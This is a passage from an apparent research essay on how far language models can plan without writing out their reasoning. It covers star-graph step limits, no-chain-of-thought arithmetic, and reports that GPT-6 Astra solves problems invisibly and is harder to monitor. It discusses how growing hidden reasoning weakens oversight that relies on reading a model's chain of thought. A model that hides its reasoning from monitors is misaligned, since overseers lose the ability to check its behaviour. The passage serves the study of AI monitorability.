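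This also explains why Saparov and colleagues' tiny models could look so much further ahead. A model that learns to trace back three connections on three-step graphs needs only one more operation to solve four-step graphs. If each operation has ten candidates, learning eight operations one at a time takes about 80 tries, while finding all eight together takes 100 million. Real training doesn't search blindly through a list, but the difference is large enough to make a mix of easy and hard cases very valuable.

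Ordinary text presumably contains such a mix, since it includes many short inferences as well as long ones. The five-step ceiling after training on a single depth may therefore understate what language models can learn in general. The tests of GPT-5.4 are better evidence of what they can learn, because they measure a model's ability after ordinary training, and the limit was still seven steps.

Xu and colleagues infer that models may have to write out more complex plans, which would make it more reasonable to rely on a model's written reasoning to detect misbehaviour.

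### Newer models without written reasoning

More recent results show models doing much more without writing out their steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested models on arithmetic, with ten examples in the prompt and no written working. GPT-5.5 multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 98.5% of the time. This rose to 100% when the model counted from 1 to 100 before answering, which gave it extra forward passes but still no written working.

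Multiplication isn't a direct test of planning depth. Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves sixteen products of single digits, but a network can compute those at the same time and then add them up. High accuracy may therefore depend more on breadth than on a long chain of steps. Xu and colleagues found that larger models improve most in breadth.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to go further. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that the model appears to solve hard competition mathematics without visible reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes the model as much better than Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at working without a chain of thought, and therefore harder to oversee by reading its reasoning.

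According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), reasoning without a chain of thought improves as base models get better at predicting text, and with some changes to their architecture. This finding is the strongest evidence that the ability is rising across models, not just in one unusual model. OpenAI expects written reasoning to become a less reliable guide as models grow more intelligent.

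None of these results gives a number of steps comparable to seven. A competition problem may have a short solution, or a model may recognise the method from similar problems. The newest models may still have a ceiling on star graphs, but it would be a mistake to assume that it is the same as GPT-5.4's.

It may have moved partly because Astra uses recurrent depth, running some of its layers more than once for each token, much as the Sokoban agents do for each move. This allows more steps in sequence before the model has to write anything. The Stack reports that OpenAI was confident that changes in architecture hadn't made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor, and that the shift correlated with its greater ability to work without writing. Recurrence may still have contributed to that ability, since OpenAI's later study found that some architectural changes improve it.

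Recurrence may also make a long plan easier to discover. An ordinary transformer has to learn to trace back one connection separately in each of several layers, whereas a recurrent one can learn the operation once and repeat it. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, compared five versions of one small transformer on a path-finding task. The ordinary version and one that wrote out its reasoning solved problems of the lengths they had trained on but did poorly on longer ones. Two versions that fed their internal states back through the network did better on the longer problems, and their activations suggested that they worked forwards through the graph, one set of reachable nodes at a time.
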